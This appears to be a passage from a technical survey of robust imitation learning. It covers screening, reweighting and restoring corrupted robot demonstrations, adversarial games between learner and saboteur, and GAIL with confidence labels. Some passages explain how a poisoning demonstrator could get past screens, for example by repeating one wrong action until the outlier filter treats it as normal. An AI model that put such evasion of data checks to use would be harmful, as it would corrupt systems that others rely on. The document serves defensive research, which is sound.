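The return check also needs access to rewards, which imitation learning normally lacks. A learner that can measure returns could more simply train one policy with the doubtful demonstrations and one without them, run both, and keep the better one. This takes almost no effort in a computer game, but a bad trial on a real robot can break something. Checking the demonstrations before training is therefore more useful on a robot, although someone still has to provide the returns.

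The last requirement is that clean trajectories resemble one another. Suppose half the honest pilots pass to the left of a tall rock and half pass to the right. A new left-hand trajectory looks strange if the reference set is mostly right-hand ones. Joining the parts can also fail, even if every trajectory is screened correctly. A sub-policy trained on left-hand approaches may hand over to one trained on right-hand recordings, at a position where neither has learned what to do. The slightly lower return with three parts may partly reflect the extra handover, though the experiment does not isolate the cause.

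The adversary in *Divide and Repair* also produced its 36 datasets in advance, without reacting to the classifier. The results therefore show one good response by the learner, but the adversary had no chance to adapt to it.

### Why the two sides may chase each other

A small invented game shows what can happen when the demonstrator gets another turn. The learner chooses between a lenient screen and a strict one, and the demonstrator chooses between light and heavy alteration. Each entry in the payoff matrix is the amount of return the learner loses. The game is zero-sum because the learner wants to minimize this loss and the demonstrator wants to maximize it.

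| | Light alteration | Heavy alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient screen | 30 | 250 |
| Strict screen | 80 | 20 |

A lenient screen lets in heavy alteration, which is disastrous for the learner, while a strict screen catches it with little harm to the learner. Against light alteration, the strict screen does worse than the lenient one because it still misses some altered parts of the demonstrations and discards many good ones.

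If the learner starts with a lenient screen and the demonstrator with light alteration, the loss is 30. The demonstrator then switches to heavy alteration, which raises the loss to 250. The learner responds with a strict screen, which lowers it to 20. The demonstrator returns to light alteration, and the loss rises to 80. The strict screen does more harm than good against light alteration, so the learner relaxes it and the loss returns to 30. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because one side can always do better by switching.

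The four losses in the cycle average 95. The players pass through the same four situations in the same order if they move at once, each choosing the best reply to what the other did in the previous round.

The equilibrium is in mixed strategies. Let p be the probability that the learner is lenient. Its expected loss is

30p + 80(1 − p) = 80 − 50p against light alteration, and

250p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 230p against heavy alteration.

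If one of these were larger, the demonstrator would always choose it, so the learner does best by making them equal. Then 280p = 60, so p = 3/14. Let q be the probability of light alteration. The learner's expected loss is 250 − 220q with the lenient screen and 20 + 60q with the strict one. The demonstrator makes these equal, so 280q = 230 and q = 23/28. In equilibrium, the learner is lenient about 21% of the time, the demonstrator alters lightly about 82% of the time, and the expected loss is 970/14, or about 69.

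A learner that picks its screen at random with these odds therefore loses about 69 per round whatever the demonstrator does. A learner that keeps reacting to the last attack loses 95, and one that is always strict loses 80 because the demonstrator settles on light alteration. Perhaps more surprisingly, the demonstrator uses heavy alteration less than one time in five, even though it has by far the largest possible payoff. The main effect of heavy alteration is to keep the learner from loosening its screen.

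None of these numbers come from Dasgupta's experiments. With real thresholds and a continuous σ, each side would have many more than two choices, and solving the game would require measuring the loss for each combination. But the same cycle can arise whenever the best screen for mild attacks works badly against severe ones.

### When the learner commits first

The learner may have to announce its screen. For instance, a group that runs an open robot dataset might publish its rules for contributions, and a saboteur can read them before preparing one. This makes the learner the leader in a Stackelberg game. In the 2×2 example, a learner that announces a fixed screen does best with the strict one, which gives a loss of 80. If it announces the 3/14 lottery and keeps each draw secret, the loss stays at 69.

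Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, developed a general version for predictive models such as spam filters. The learner chooses the filter's parameters w. The data generator, who stands for all the senders of email together, sees w and changes the messages from D to Ḋ. Each side has its own cost. The learner pays for misclassified messages, with a penalty for an overly complex filter. The data generator pays when its messages score badly, and it also pays for changing them, in proportion to the squared distance between the old and new versions. The learner solves

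min over w, max over Ḋ in R(w), of the learner's cost at (w, Ḋ),

where R(w) is the set of changes that are cheapest overall for the data generator once it has seen w. The inner maximum is there for ties. If several changes suit the data generator equally well, the learner assumes it will get the one that is worst for the learner.

The data generator's costs make the game non-zero-sum. A spammer, for example, wants to deliver advertisements and has no interest in ruining the filter for its own sake. Brückner and Scheffer argue that preparing for the worst possible behaviour from such an opponent is often too pessimistic.

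The 2×2 game can show how much this pessimism adds to the learner's loss. Suppose heavy alteration lowers the demonstrator's payoff by 100, because of the work or the risk of exposure, while the learner's losses stay the same. Heavy alteration is then worth 150 to the demonstrator against a lenient screen and −80 against a strict one. If the learner is lenient with probability p, the demonstrator expects 80 − 50p from light alteration and 230p − 80 from heavy alteration, so it prefers light alteration when p is below 4/7. The learner can therefore announce that it will be lenient slightly less than 4/7 of the time. The demonstrator responds with light alteration, and the learner's expected loss is just above 51.

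A learner that overlooked the cost and kept the old lottery would still lose 69. A learner that moved at the same time as the demonstrator would also lose 69, because in that equilibrium the demonstrator still chooses light alteration 23/28 of the time. Commitment lowers the loss by about 18 points here because the announcement influences what the demonstrator does. But the learner has to stay a little below 4/7. At exactly 4/7 the demonstrator is indifferent, and the loss would be 151 if it chose heavy alteration, which is the danger the rule about ties guards against.

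Brückner and Scheffer trained each of their filters on 400 of the oldest messages in an email archive and tested it on later ones, using four archives in all. Their logistic version, which assumes that the sender wants messages delivered, did significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 57 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. Against a Stackelberg filter that assumed a purely hostile sender, it won 48 comparisons and lost 9. This supports the point about pessimism, but only indirectly, because the spammers in these archives had never seen the filters and so could not have been responding to them. The test measured how well each filter handled spam that changed over the years. In the one archive that covered only a few months, most of the methods performed about equally well.

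Stackelberg prediction games differ from the screening of demonstrations in their timing. In a Stackelberg prediction game, the training data are genuine, and the data generator changes messages after the filter is in use. Dasgupta's demonstrator alters the training data before any policy exists. At that stage the learner can commit only to a screening rule, so the analogy holds for a published screening rule but not for the finished policy.

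If the demonstrator moves first and the learner sees its move, the problem becomes almost trivial. Brückner and Scheffer point out that a learner that knows how the data will change only has to train on the changed data. In the original 2×2 game, a demonstrator who committed to a visible choice could inflict a loss of at most 30. Dasgupta's demonstrator also moves first, but it has an advantage because σ stays hidden from the learner.

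If neither side sees the other's choice, the natural model is a game with simultaneous moves. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) studies this case and explains why it requires stronger assumptions. Each player must know the other's loss function and trust the other to act rationally, and there must be only one equilibrium. If there are two and each player follows a different one, the result can be arbitrarily bad for both. The paper proves that an equilibrium exists when, among other things, the losses are smooth and convex and every point between two available options is also available. A screen that accepts or rejects a part at a sharp threshold does not meet these conditions, because a tiny change in the data can cause a large jump in the loss.

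Brückner and colleagues also note that when the learner can add each new attack to its training data and update its model, the interaction should be modeled as a repeated simultaneous game. Dasgupta's rounds fit this description reasonably well. A Stackelberg model would suit a learner whose screen is public and hard to change.

### Two games with solutions

Leader-follower problems are hard to solve because evaluating each of the leader's choices requires working out the follower's best reply. They are NP-hard in general, meaning no known method solves all large instances efficiently. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, study an exception. The learner fits a linear predictor w to features x, the data provider wants the prediction to equal some target z instead of the true value, and both use squared error.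 The provider's loss also includes γ times the squared size of its change to x.

The provider's best reply then has an explicit formula. After the change, the prediction is

(αz + w·x) / (1 + α), with α = ‖w‖²/γ.

The prediction is a weighted average of the value the provider wants and the value the honest data would have given. If the honest prediction is 100, the provider wants 200 and α is 0.25, the prediction is 120. Large weights in w make α larger and the predictor easier to manipulate, while a high manipulation cost makes α smaller. The learner can therefore protect itself by relying less on features that the provider can change.

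Substituting this formula leaves a problem with only one player. Earlier researchers found a change of variables that turns it into ordinary least squares with the solution restricted to the surface of a sphere. This is one of the few non-convex problems for which algorithms can reliably find the global optimum. Wei and colleagues give a faster algorithm and prove that it reaches the global optimum if one of its settings is large enough. The approach depends on the explicit formula for the provider's reply, and no such formula is available for a demonstrator altering trajectories that will train a neural network.

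A closer parallel to Dasgupta's game comes from distributed computing. In *Game of Coding*, Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2024) consider a data collector who asks several computers for a number u. One computer is honest and reports u with a random error of at most Δ. An adversary controls the others, and the collector cannot tell which computer is honest. The collector commits to a threshold η, accepts the reports only if the highest and lowest differ by at most ηΔ, and then estimates u as the midpoint of those two. The adversary sees η before choosing its false reports. It wants the estimate to be wrong, but it also wants the collector to accept, because such systems reward only accepted reports.

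Suppose Δ = 1, η = 2, and the honest error is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. If the adversary's computers all report u + 1, the collector always accepts, and the average squared error of its estimate is 1/3. If they report u + 2, the collector accepts only when the honest error is positive, which is half the time, but the average squared error of the accepted estimates rises to about 1.6. A corrupting demonstrator faces the same trade-off between damage and detection.

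Akbari Nodehi and colleagues solve the game by first calculating a curve for each threshold, which shows the largest error the adversary can cause at each probability of acceptance. The adversary picks the point it prefers on the curve. The collector can predict that choice, so it picks the threshold that leads to the best result for itself. They also prove that controlling more computers doesn't help the adversary. Its best strategy is to have them all send the same number, and because the collector looks only at the highest and lowest numbers, a hundred false reports have no more effect than one.

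The same method could in principle solve Dasgupta's game, but it would need a curve for each pair of thresholds, showing the greatest loss of return that a demonstrator can cause at each acceptance rate. The σ figures give the loss at four strengths, but not the rate at which each strength gets past each screen. In the coding game, everyone also knows the distribution of the honest computer's error, so the collector knows how much disagreement is normal. To set its thresholds as confidently, a screening learner would have to know how much honest demonstrations differ from one another, which is harder because a small reference set gives only a rough idea of that.

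## Weighting, dropping or restoring demonstrations

Dasgupta's screening learner compares each demonstration with a reference set. A learner without one can only compare demonstrations with one another. It can then give the odd ones less weight, drop them or try to repair them. Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier robot-learning study, RoboMimic, in which leaving out the worst demonstrations from a mixed-quality dataset produced a better policy. Finding the worst demonstrations is hard when nobody has labelled them.

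None of the methods below models a saboteur who reacts to the defence. Some have a second player, but it is part of the training procedure and, depending on the method, controls the weights of the demonstrations, the policy of an imagined demonstrator, or the conditions in which the learner acts.

### Feature matching and entropy

The method of Hussein and colleagues, called RM-ENT, describes a task through features, which are numbers fᵢ(s, a) computed from a state and an action. In the driving example, a feature might be 1 when the car brakes at a red light and 0 otherwise. The learned policy π must have the same average features as the demonstrations:

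Σₛ p̃(s) Σₐ π(a|s) fᵢ(s, a) = Σₛ p̃(s) Σₐ π̃(a|s) fᵢ(s, a) for every i,

where p̃(s) is the share of the recorded steps spent in state s and π̃ is the demonstrated behaviour. If the demonstrators brake at 90% of red lights, the policy must too.

Many policies meet this condition. One of them always brakes on nine streets out of ten and never on the tenth. RM-ENT chooses the policy with the highest entropy, which brakes with probability 0.9 on every street, because the features give no reason to treat the streets differently. The solution always has the form

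π(a|s) = exp(Σᵢ λᵢ fᵢ(s, a)) / z(s),

where the λᵢ are fitted numbers and z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is multinomial logistic regression, a standard classifier. Without weights, RM-ENT is therefore behaviour cloning with a simple model and hand-chosen features.

The weights bring in the second player. Each demonstration d gets a weight w_d between 0 and 1, and the weights must sum to M, the number of demonstrations the learner is prepared to trust. The game is

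min over w, max over π, of Σ_d w_d Σₛ p̃(s, d) H(π(·|s)),

where H is the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, p̃(s, d) is the share of state s in demonstration d, and the policy must match the weighted average of the features. The weighting player lowers the entropy by choosing demonstrations that agree with one another.

Hussein, Crowe and colleagues, in *Robust Behavior Cloning with Adversarial Demonstration Detection*, a follow-up to RM-ENT, replace the inner maximisation with an equivalent minimisation over λ. The problem becomes

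min over w and λ of (1/M) Σ_d w_d ℓ_d(λ),

where ℓ_d is the policy's log loss on demonstration d. Both players now minimise the same quantity, so the conflict between them has disappeared. For a fixed policy, the best weights are 1 for the M demonstrations that it fits best and 0 for the rest. RM-ENT therefore amounts to finding the M demonstrations that a single policy can fit most closely.

### How many demonstrations to trust

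Suppose five demonstrations pass through one state, and three go left and two go right. The features identify the action, so the policy reproduces each action's share of the total weight. The table shows the weights with the lowest entropy for each value of M.

| M | Demonstrations kept | Entropy | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Two lefts, or both rights | 0 | Always left, or always right |
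| 3 | Three lefts | 0 | Always left |
| 4 | Three lefts and one right | 0.56 | Left 75% of the time |
| 5 | All five | 0.67 | Left 60% of the time |

With M = 3, the method keeps the three lefts. With M = 2, it could keep the two rights or any two lefts, because each pair agrees equally well. With M = 4, it must keep at least one right. If the rights are corrupted, M must be larger than the number of corrupted demonstrations and no larger than the number of clean ones. Half the dataset is a safe choice when fewer than half the demonstrations are corrupted and the clean ones agree.

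The second condition can fail even if the first holds. Suppose four good drivers meet an obstacle, and two pass on the left and two on the right, while three bad drivers hit it head-on. With M = 4, keeping the four good drivers gives an entropy of 0.69. Keeping the three bad drivers and one good one gives 0.56, so the weighting player chooses the second set. The criterion measures agreement, and a minority that makes the same mistake can agree more than a majority split between two good solutions.

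Because the joint problem over w and λ is not convex, the solver may also miss the global minimum, as Hussein, Crowe and colleagues acknowledge. In the five-demonstration example with M = 3, suppose the solver starts with a policy that favours right. The three demonstrations that fit best are then the two rights and one left. Refitting the policy to them gives right a probability of 2/3, and the same three still fit best. A small change to the weights raises the loss, so the solver can stay there even though keeping the three lefts would reduce the loss to zero.

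### From a small grid to making tea

Hussein and colleagues first tested RM-ENT on a 5 × 5 grid, where the agent walks from one corner to the opposite one. With two correct demonstrations that took different routes, the policy was 100% accurate. With two correct demonstrations and one that was consistently wrong, RM-ENT gave the wrong one zero weight, and the policy was 83% accurate. With two correct demonstrations and three random ones, it gave the random ones zero weight, and the policy was 92% accurate.

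In both tests with lower accuracy, the two correct demonstrations followed the same route, so the policy saw less of the grid than in the clean test. This probably explains the lower accuracies, since the bad demonstrations had no weight. The random demonstrations were also easier to detect than might be expected from their number. Random walkers contradict themselves and one another, so correct demonstrations can stand out even when outnumbered.

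The next tests used Mountain-Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and Acrobot, in which a two-part pendulum has to swing its tip upwards. Hussein and colleagues corrupted expert recordings by swapping the actions, for instance replacing every push in one direction with a push in the other. On clean data, RM-ENT did about as well as ordinary behaviour cloning. It kept that performance when a minority of the demonstrations were corrupted, while the other methods got worse. When corrupted demonstrations outnumbered good ones, every method learned a nearly random policy.

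Swapping the actions in an existing recording makes detection easier, because the two versions contradict each other in the same states. In the follow-up, Hussein, Crowe and colleagues carried out each wrong action in the simulator, so the car also went somewhere else. Any contradiction then depends more on whether the features treat different states as similar. They compared their method, which used no simulated steps during training, with GAIL and two related methods that used 1.5 million. They also taught a real robot arm to make tea.

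Hand-chosen features do not suit video. Hussein and Begum (2022), in *Detecting Incorrect Visual Demonstrations for Improved Policy Learning*, used neural networks to divide each video into sub-tasks and extract features from them. The model predicts the next sub-task, and the same min-max problem sets a weight for each video. In the videos, three people made tea 12 times each. The incorrect videos showed them leaving out the tea bag or the hot water, or leaving the oven on.

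Hussein and Begum found step labels too unreliable to use the simpler approach of comparing the list of steps in each video. On a public set of salad-making videos, the best segmentation program labelled 83% of frames correctly but identified only 70% of sub-tasks, even allowing up to 30% of a sub-task's frames to be wrong. The weighting method tolerated these errors and still detected incorrect videos when they made up 40% of the set, with M equal to half the number of videos.

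The tea dataset also shows that "correct" can depend closely on what most people do. Most participants added the tea bag before the sugar and milk. Hussein and Begum classed the less common order, adding the tea bag after both, as sub-optimal, although it also produces a cup of tea.

### When the weighting player opposes the learner

In distributionally robust optimisation, an adversary weights the demonstrations to maximise the learner's loss, and the learner minimises its loss under that weighting. The adversary can choose any distribution within some set around the recorded one, which allows for conditions after training that differ from those in the recordings. For example, if only 3% of the recordings show wet roads, a policy can drive badly in the rain and still have a low average loss. The adversary can put more weight on those recordings, which forces the learner to improve on wet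 roads.

A corrupted action also has a high loss under a policy that fits the other demonstrations, so the adversary gives it more weight too. In the five-demonstration example, suppose the weights still lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 3, but the weighting player now maximises the learner's log loss. Let p be the learner's probability of going left. If p is above 0.5, the adversary gives full weight to both rights and the remaining weight to the lefts, and the learner can reduce its loss by lowering p. If p is below 0.5, the adversary puts all the weight on the three lefts, and the learner can reduce its loss by raising p. The learner therefore settles at p = 0.5.

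Ordinary cloning goes left 60% of the time on these data, and RM-ENT with M = 3 always goes left. Reversing the weighting player's goal changes the policy from one that ignores the minority to one that gives it equal weight. This is the method's purpose when the minority demonstrations come from driving on a wet road, but if they come from a saboteur, it gives bad data more influence.

An outlier-robust version can combine the two ideas. The learner first sets aside the worst-fitted data, up to the expected corruption rate, and the adversary reweights only the rest. If the learner can ignore two of the five demonstrations, it goes left every time, because ignoring the two that go right leaves no loss. However, a learner that can ignore 5% of its data can also ignore every wet-road recording if those make up only 3%. The loss alone does not separate rare correct behaviour from rare wrong behaviour,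 so the learner needs other evidence, such as a reference set or a record of the weather.

### Games against an imagined demonstrator

Another family of games leaves the weights alone and gives the adversary a whole policy. Chen, Monfort and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Inverse Optimal Control for General Imitation Learning Losses and Embodiment Transfer*, start from the fact that a few recordings leave much of the demonstrator's behaviour unknown. Their adversary fills the gaps in the way that is worst for the learner. The game is

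min over π̂, max over π̌ in Ξ, of E[Σₜ loss(ŝₜ, šₜ)],

where π̂ is the learner's policy, π̌ is the adversary's estimate of the demonstrator's policy, and ŝₜ and šₜ are the states they reach at time t. The set Ξ contains the policies whose average features match the recordings. The adversary can choose any behaviour that is consistent with these averages.

The choice of loss affects how the learner treats corrupted data. Suppose 10% of the recorded drivers accelerate at a red light. The adversary must then brake 90% of the time. If the loss counts mismatched actions, the learner does best to brake every time, even though this mismatches the adversary 10% of the time. With log loss, the learner copies the recorded drivers and accelerates 10% of the time, as behaviour cloning does.

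Chen, Monfort and colleagues prove that their learner minimises the chosen loss if the features are detailed enough to leave only the true policy in Ξ. For less detailed features, they prove that if the true policy lies in Ξ with probability at least 1 − α, the learner's expected loss exceeds the value of the game with probability at most α. When the true policy is in Ξ, the adversary could have chosen it, so it cannot give the learner a higher expected loss than the adversary's best choice does.

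Corrupted demonstrations undermine this guarantee because they move the averages that define Ξ. An expert who always brakes is not among the policies that brake 90% of the time. In the example, the learner happens to choose correctly anyway, but if 60% of the drivers were reckless, it would always accelerate. The value of the game would be 0.4, but the learner would disagree with the true expert every time.

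To solve the game, Chen, Monfort and colleagues turn the matching condition into a reward on features and treat each player's policy as a mixture of deterministic ones. Because the full table of deterministic policies is far too large to write down, they start with a few policies on each side and solve that small game. They then solve an ordinary planning problem to find each player's best response to the other's solution, and add those responses to the game. They repeat these steps until neither player has a better response to add.

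Their two experiments tested imitation in general and did not include deliberately corrupted demonstrations. On simulated grids, their method stayed closer to the demonstrator's path than an older method, maximum margin planning, including when the learner moved less reliably than the demonstrator or had to go around obstacles. They also used recordings of a human operator to train a camera to follow high-school basketball games. Their method made smaller errors and moved the camera more smoothly than linear regression did.

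Bashiri, Ziebart and Zhang (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, made the same kind of game easier to solve. They describe each player by its occupancy measure, or by a separate distribution over state-action pairs for each time step, instead of a mixture of complete policies. This makes the problem convex, and the number of variables grows in proportion to the number of states, actions and time steps, whereas the number of complete policies grows exponentially. On their largest grid problem, the new method took 881 seconds and the older one took 4,970, with almost equal results. They also prove that with log loss, the method reduces to maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations.

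Bashiri and colleagues claim that their method is robust to noisy demonstrations. In a simulated highway test, they trained it on examples from a driver who chose actions at random but favoured rewarding routes. It performed well, while two older methods got worse as the number of examples grew. The test covered errors scattered around good behaviour, but not a driver who kept making the same mistake, and it did not vary the corruption rate.

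Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) use "distributionally robust" in a different sense in a more recent paper, also called *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*. They try to protect a robot from its own policy errors, mistakes in the model of how it moves, and outside disturbances, but they don't check whether the expert was right. They train the policy to match both the expert's actions and how those actions change as the state changes. A separate controller then corrects the difference between predicted and actual movement.

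In *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026) train the policy against an adversary. Around each point on the expert's path, the adversary chooses the worst distribution of states within a fixed distance, and the policy must agree with the expert there. The recordings contain no expert actions for these nearby states, so they estimate those actions from the expert's recorded action and its rate of change. Training also penalises the policy for leaving a safe region.

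In simulations, a drone had to copy an expert that flew in circles reaching the edge of the safe region. Policies trained without the new terms entered the unsafe area. The new policy followed the expert for part of the circle and, near the boundary, turned away from the expert's path. But if the demonstrations were wrong, the adversary would search around the wrong path, and the drone would learn to stick to it despite disturbances. The safety penalty could correct a bad demonstration only if its mistake led out of the safe region.

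### Weighting each action by the previous policy

Sasaki and Yamashina (2021), in *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*, dispense with the second player. Their method, BCND, assumes a noisy demonstrator with a small per-step error rate η. It works as follows:

1. Split the data into K parts, train a policy on each by behaviour cloning, and average the K policies.
2. Weight every recorded state-action pair by the probability that this average policy gives to the recorded action.
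3. Train new policies with these weights, and return to step 2.

The objective is to maximise the average of log π_θ(a|s) · π_old(a|s), where π_old is the policy from the previous round. Actions with low probability under the old policy have little influence on the new policy.

In the example with three lefts and two rights, the first round gives left a probability of 0.6. Each left then has a weight of 0.6 and each right 0.4, so the next policy goes left with probability 1.8/2.6, or 69%. The odds in favour of left grow by a factor of 1.5 each round, so the probability reaches 77% in the third round and 98% in the tenth. An even split would stay even, and if most of the demonstrations were corrupted, their share would grow in the same way.

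BCND does not need M, and because it weights individual steps, it can keep the good part of a damaged demonstration. However, it does not use the fact that someone who has made one strange choice is more likely to make another. Like ordinary cloning, it also has no clean data for states that only corrupted demonstrations reach.

Continuous actions create another problem because the weights are then probability densities. The method moves towards the mode, the action with the highest density, which may not be where most of the data lie. Suppose 80% of the recordings show correct steering with some variation, while 20% come from a stuck sensor that gives almost the same angle every time. If the correct angles are spread ten times as widely, the sensor's peak is about two and a half times as high. A policy flexible enough to represent both peaks would drift towards the sensor's angle.

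### Restoring demonstrations with diffusion models

Giving a record a low weight discards information. A record with a faulty action may still contain a correct state, and because the two are related, a learner might be able to infer one from the other. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models* (Chen, Yong and Sun, 2025) uses this relation to repair the data before training a policy.

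They model faults in the recording equipment. Each state reading and each action reading is corrupted independently with probability ε. When an action reading is corrupted, only the record is false, since the expert took the correct action and the next state resulted from it. This corruption is milder than that of the noisy demonstrator described earlier, who performs the wrong action. With ε = 0.2, 36% of state-action pairs contain at least one false reading, but only 4% contain two.

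The filtering stage compresses states and actions with two autoencoders, neural networks that learn a short description from which they can reconstruct their input. An outlier test then compares the density of descriptions around each one with the density around its neighbours. Chen, Yong and Sun label the more typical half of the states and the more typical half of the actions as clean.

The restoration stage uses diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from data in small steps. One model restores a state using its paired action, and another restores an action using its paired state. Both train only on pairs in which the state and the action passed the filter. Two other networks estimate how noisy a flagged state or action is. If the estimate is low, the method leaves it unchanged, and otherwise it removes about that much noise. The method discards pairs in which both the state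 and the action failed the filter, since neither can be used to restore the other.

The table gives success rates on three robot tasks and the average return of a simulated two-legged walker. The corruption rate was 0.4 for rotating the block and 0.2 elsewhere.

| Method | Picking up an object | Pushing an object | Rotating a block in the hand | Walking (return) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 44% | 68% | 46% | 4,457 |
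| Average of five cloned policies | 51% | 72% | 51% | 5,171 |
| BCND, five policies | 53% | 71% | 55% | 5,145 |
| Restoration, one policy | 91% | 80% | 52% | 5,066 |
| Restoration, five policies | 92% | 82% | 55% | 6,168 |

Restoration makes a large difference when the robot picks up an object and a modest one in other tasks, though it only matches BCND at rotating the block. BCND does little better than an unweighted average of five policies, and its success at pushing varied widely between runs (standard deviation 18 percentage points). Chen, Yong and Sun attribute this to early training, when the noisy data also influence the weights. The comparison somewhat disadvantages BCND, which is designed for wrong actions and cannot correct false states.

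Success in the picking task depended heavily on the filter. When Chen, Yong and Sun labelled readings as clean at random, success was 51%. The best result came from trusting half of the readings, although about 80% were clean. Trusting 80% lowered success to 71% because the filter let too many false readings through. Trusting 40% lowered it to 33% because the diffusion models had only about 1,760 of the 10,000 pairs to learn from. Trusting 30% left almost no successes.

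Restoring corrupted demonstrations badly can give worse results than leaving them unrepaired. On the walking task, generating the missing readings from scratch instead of correcting the recorded ones gave a return of 3,453, about 1,000 less than cloning the noisy data. The main comparisons don't include a version that drops the flagged pairs and trains on the rest, so they do not show how much of the gain comes from restoration and how much from filtering.

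How much restoration helps also depends on the type of noise. When every corrupted reading in the picking task was also shifted by the same amount, cloning succeeded 9% of the time and restoration raised this to 76%. With noise spread evenly over a range, cloning succeeded 75% of the time without restoration and 72% with it. Evenly spread readings have neighbours at similar densities, so the outlier test has little to detect.

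In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) have the learner consider actions near the recorded one as well, on the assumption that a person who overshot a target, for example, may have intended a slightly different action. This could help with small slips, but only if the intended action is close to the recorded one.

Chen, Yong and Sun do not try to correct accurately recorded demonstrations of poor behaviour. An adversary could exploit this by repeating one wrong action in many similar states. The repeated records would form a dense group, which the outlier test would tend to classify as normal. The diffusion models would then learn from them as clean examples, and could change correct actions into the adversary's wrong one.

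## Discriminators that tell good demonstrations from bad

Chen and colleagues' outlier test compares each record with other records, while the discriminator in GAIL compares the demonstrations with the learner's own behaviour. The discriminator is the adversary in this section and determines the learner's reward, but it does not represent an attacker.

### The GAIL game

Ho and Ermon train the policy π and the discriminator D on the objective

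min over π, max over D, of E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_data[log(1 − D(s, a))].

D(s, a) estimates the probability that a pair came from the learner rather than the demonstrations. Some later papers reverse this convention, but the formulas below all use it. Ho and Ermon also add a bonus for random behaviour, which they set to zero in all but one of their tasks.

For a fixed policy, the best discriminator has a simple form. Let ρ_π and ρ_data be the occupancy measures of the learner and the dataset, scaled to sum to 1. Each pair contributes ρ_π·log D + ρ_data·log(1 − D) to the objective, which is largest at

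D*(s, a) = ρ_π(s, a) / (ρ_π(s, a) + ρ_data(s, a)).

D* is 0.75 for a pair that the learner produces three times as often as the demonstrators do, and 0.5 for a pair that both produce equally often. Substituting D* into the objective gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. The objective is therefore lowest when the policy matches the dataset's occupancy measure exactly.

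Training only approximates this solution, by repeating three steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record what it does.
2. Adjust the discriminator slightly to separate these recordings from the demonstrations.
3. Treat −log D as a reward and improve the policy with one step of reinforcement learning, limiting how far it can change.

Because the policy learns from total reward over time, it also avoids actions that look fine now but lead to states where no demonstrator goes. This is GAIL's main advantage over behaviour cloning. In Ho and Ermon's tests on simulated robots, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with few demonstrations. On the hardest task, controlling a humanoid, it matched the expert with every dataset size, while cloning never got above 60%. Cloning did better on a simple reaching task. GAIL also needed about as much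 practice in the simulator as the experts needed to learn the tasks from rewards.

### What GAIL learns from mixed data

The objective has no term for the quality of the demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrators accelerate at a red light in 30% of the demonstrations and brake in the rest. The table shows the rewards for a learner that reaches the light as often as they do and brakes 90% of the time.

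| Action | Share, learner | Share, demonstrations | D* | Reward, −log D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Accelerate | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.39 |

Accelerating earns more than twice the reward of braking because the demonstrators accelerate more often than the learner does. The next update therefore makes the learner accelerate more often. The two rewards become equal, at 0.69, when the learner accelerates 30% of the time.

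Tangkaratt and colleagues show that this happens with any mixture of expert and non-expert data if the policy is flexible enough to represent it. Let ρ_E(s) and ρ_N(s) be how often the expert and the non-expert visit state s. The solution is

π*(a|s) = [(1 − ε)·ρ_E(s)·π_E(a|s) + ε·ρ_N(s)·π_N(a|s)] / [(1 − ε)·ρ_E(s) + ε·ρ_N(s)].

In each state, the learner copies each demonstrator in proportion to their share of the data there. It copies only the non-expert in states that only the non-expert visits.

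The learner can end up less reliable than the dataset. If the same 30% of drivers run every red light, 70% of the demonstrations brake at all ten red lights on a route. The learner chooses independently at each light, so it brakes at all ten with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The occupancy measure records how often drivers brake and accelerate at red lights, but not that the same drivers accelerate every time.

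### Confidence labels

One remedy is to ask people which data to trust. In *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) give some state-action pairs a confidence score r(s, a), the probability that the pair came from the optimal policy. They argue that scoring is easier than demonstrating, since a basketball fan can recognise good play without being able to produce it.

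If every pair had a score, GAIL would need only a small correction. By Bayes' rule, the expert's occupancy measure is r·ρ_data/(1 − ε), so the learner can multiply each demonstrated pair's term in the objective by r/(1 − ε). In the red-light example, braking has r = 1 and a weight of 1.43, while accelerating has r = 0 and a weight of 0, so in the weighted data the driver always brakes. At a green light, where careful and reckless drivers both keep going, r is 0.7 and the weight is 1. A person might well score this good driving as 1 instead of 0.7, but the error would do little harm because it would only give green lights too much weight.

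Wu and colleagues propose two ways to manage with scores on only part of the data. 2IWIL, short for two-step importance weighting imitation learning, first trains a classifier g to predict the missing scores, then runs the weighted version of GAIL. With a score for every pair, the classifier's loss on each would be

r·ℓ(g) + (1 − r)·ℓ(−g) = r·[ℓ(g) − ℓ(−g)] + ℓ(−g),

where ℓ(g) is the loss if the pair is optimal and ℓ(−g) the loss if it is not. The last term doesn't contain r, so unlabelled pairs can help to estimate its average. They cannot replace the labels, but they make the estimate less variable.

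IC-GAIL, the other method, adds bad pairs to the learner's data instead of removing them from the demonstrations, and it doesn't use this classifier. The discriminator compares the dataset with a blend of learner behaviour (1 − ε) and non-expert behaviour (ε). The non-expert part comes from the labelled pairs, weighted by 1 − r. In the red-light example, this part already accounts for every acceleration in the dataset, so the blend can match the dataset only if the learner always brakes.

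When good data are scarce, the learning signal is weak because the learner makes up only a small part of the blend. Wu and colleagues therefore set the learner's share to at least 0.7, although only about a third of their data were optimal. This changes the solution. With a share of 0.7, the blend matches the data when 0.7x + 0.3 = 2/3, where x is the non-expert share of the learner's behaviour. This gives an x of about 0.52, which is better than the 0.67 of plain GAIL but far from expert behaviour. Yet IC-GAIL came close to the optimal return in four tasks, so the matching argument does not fully explain its success.

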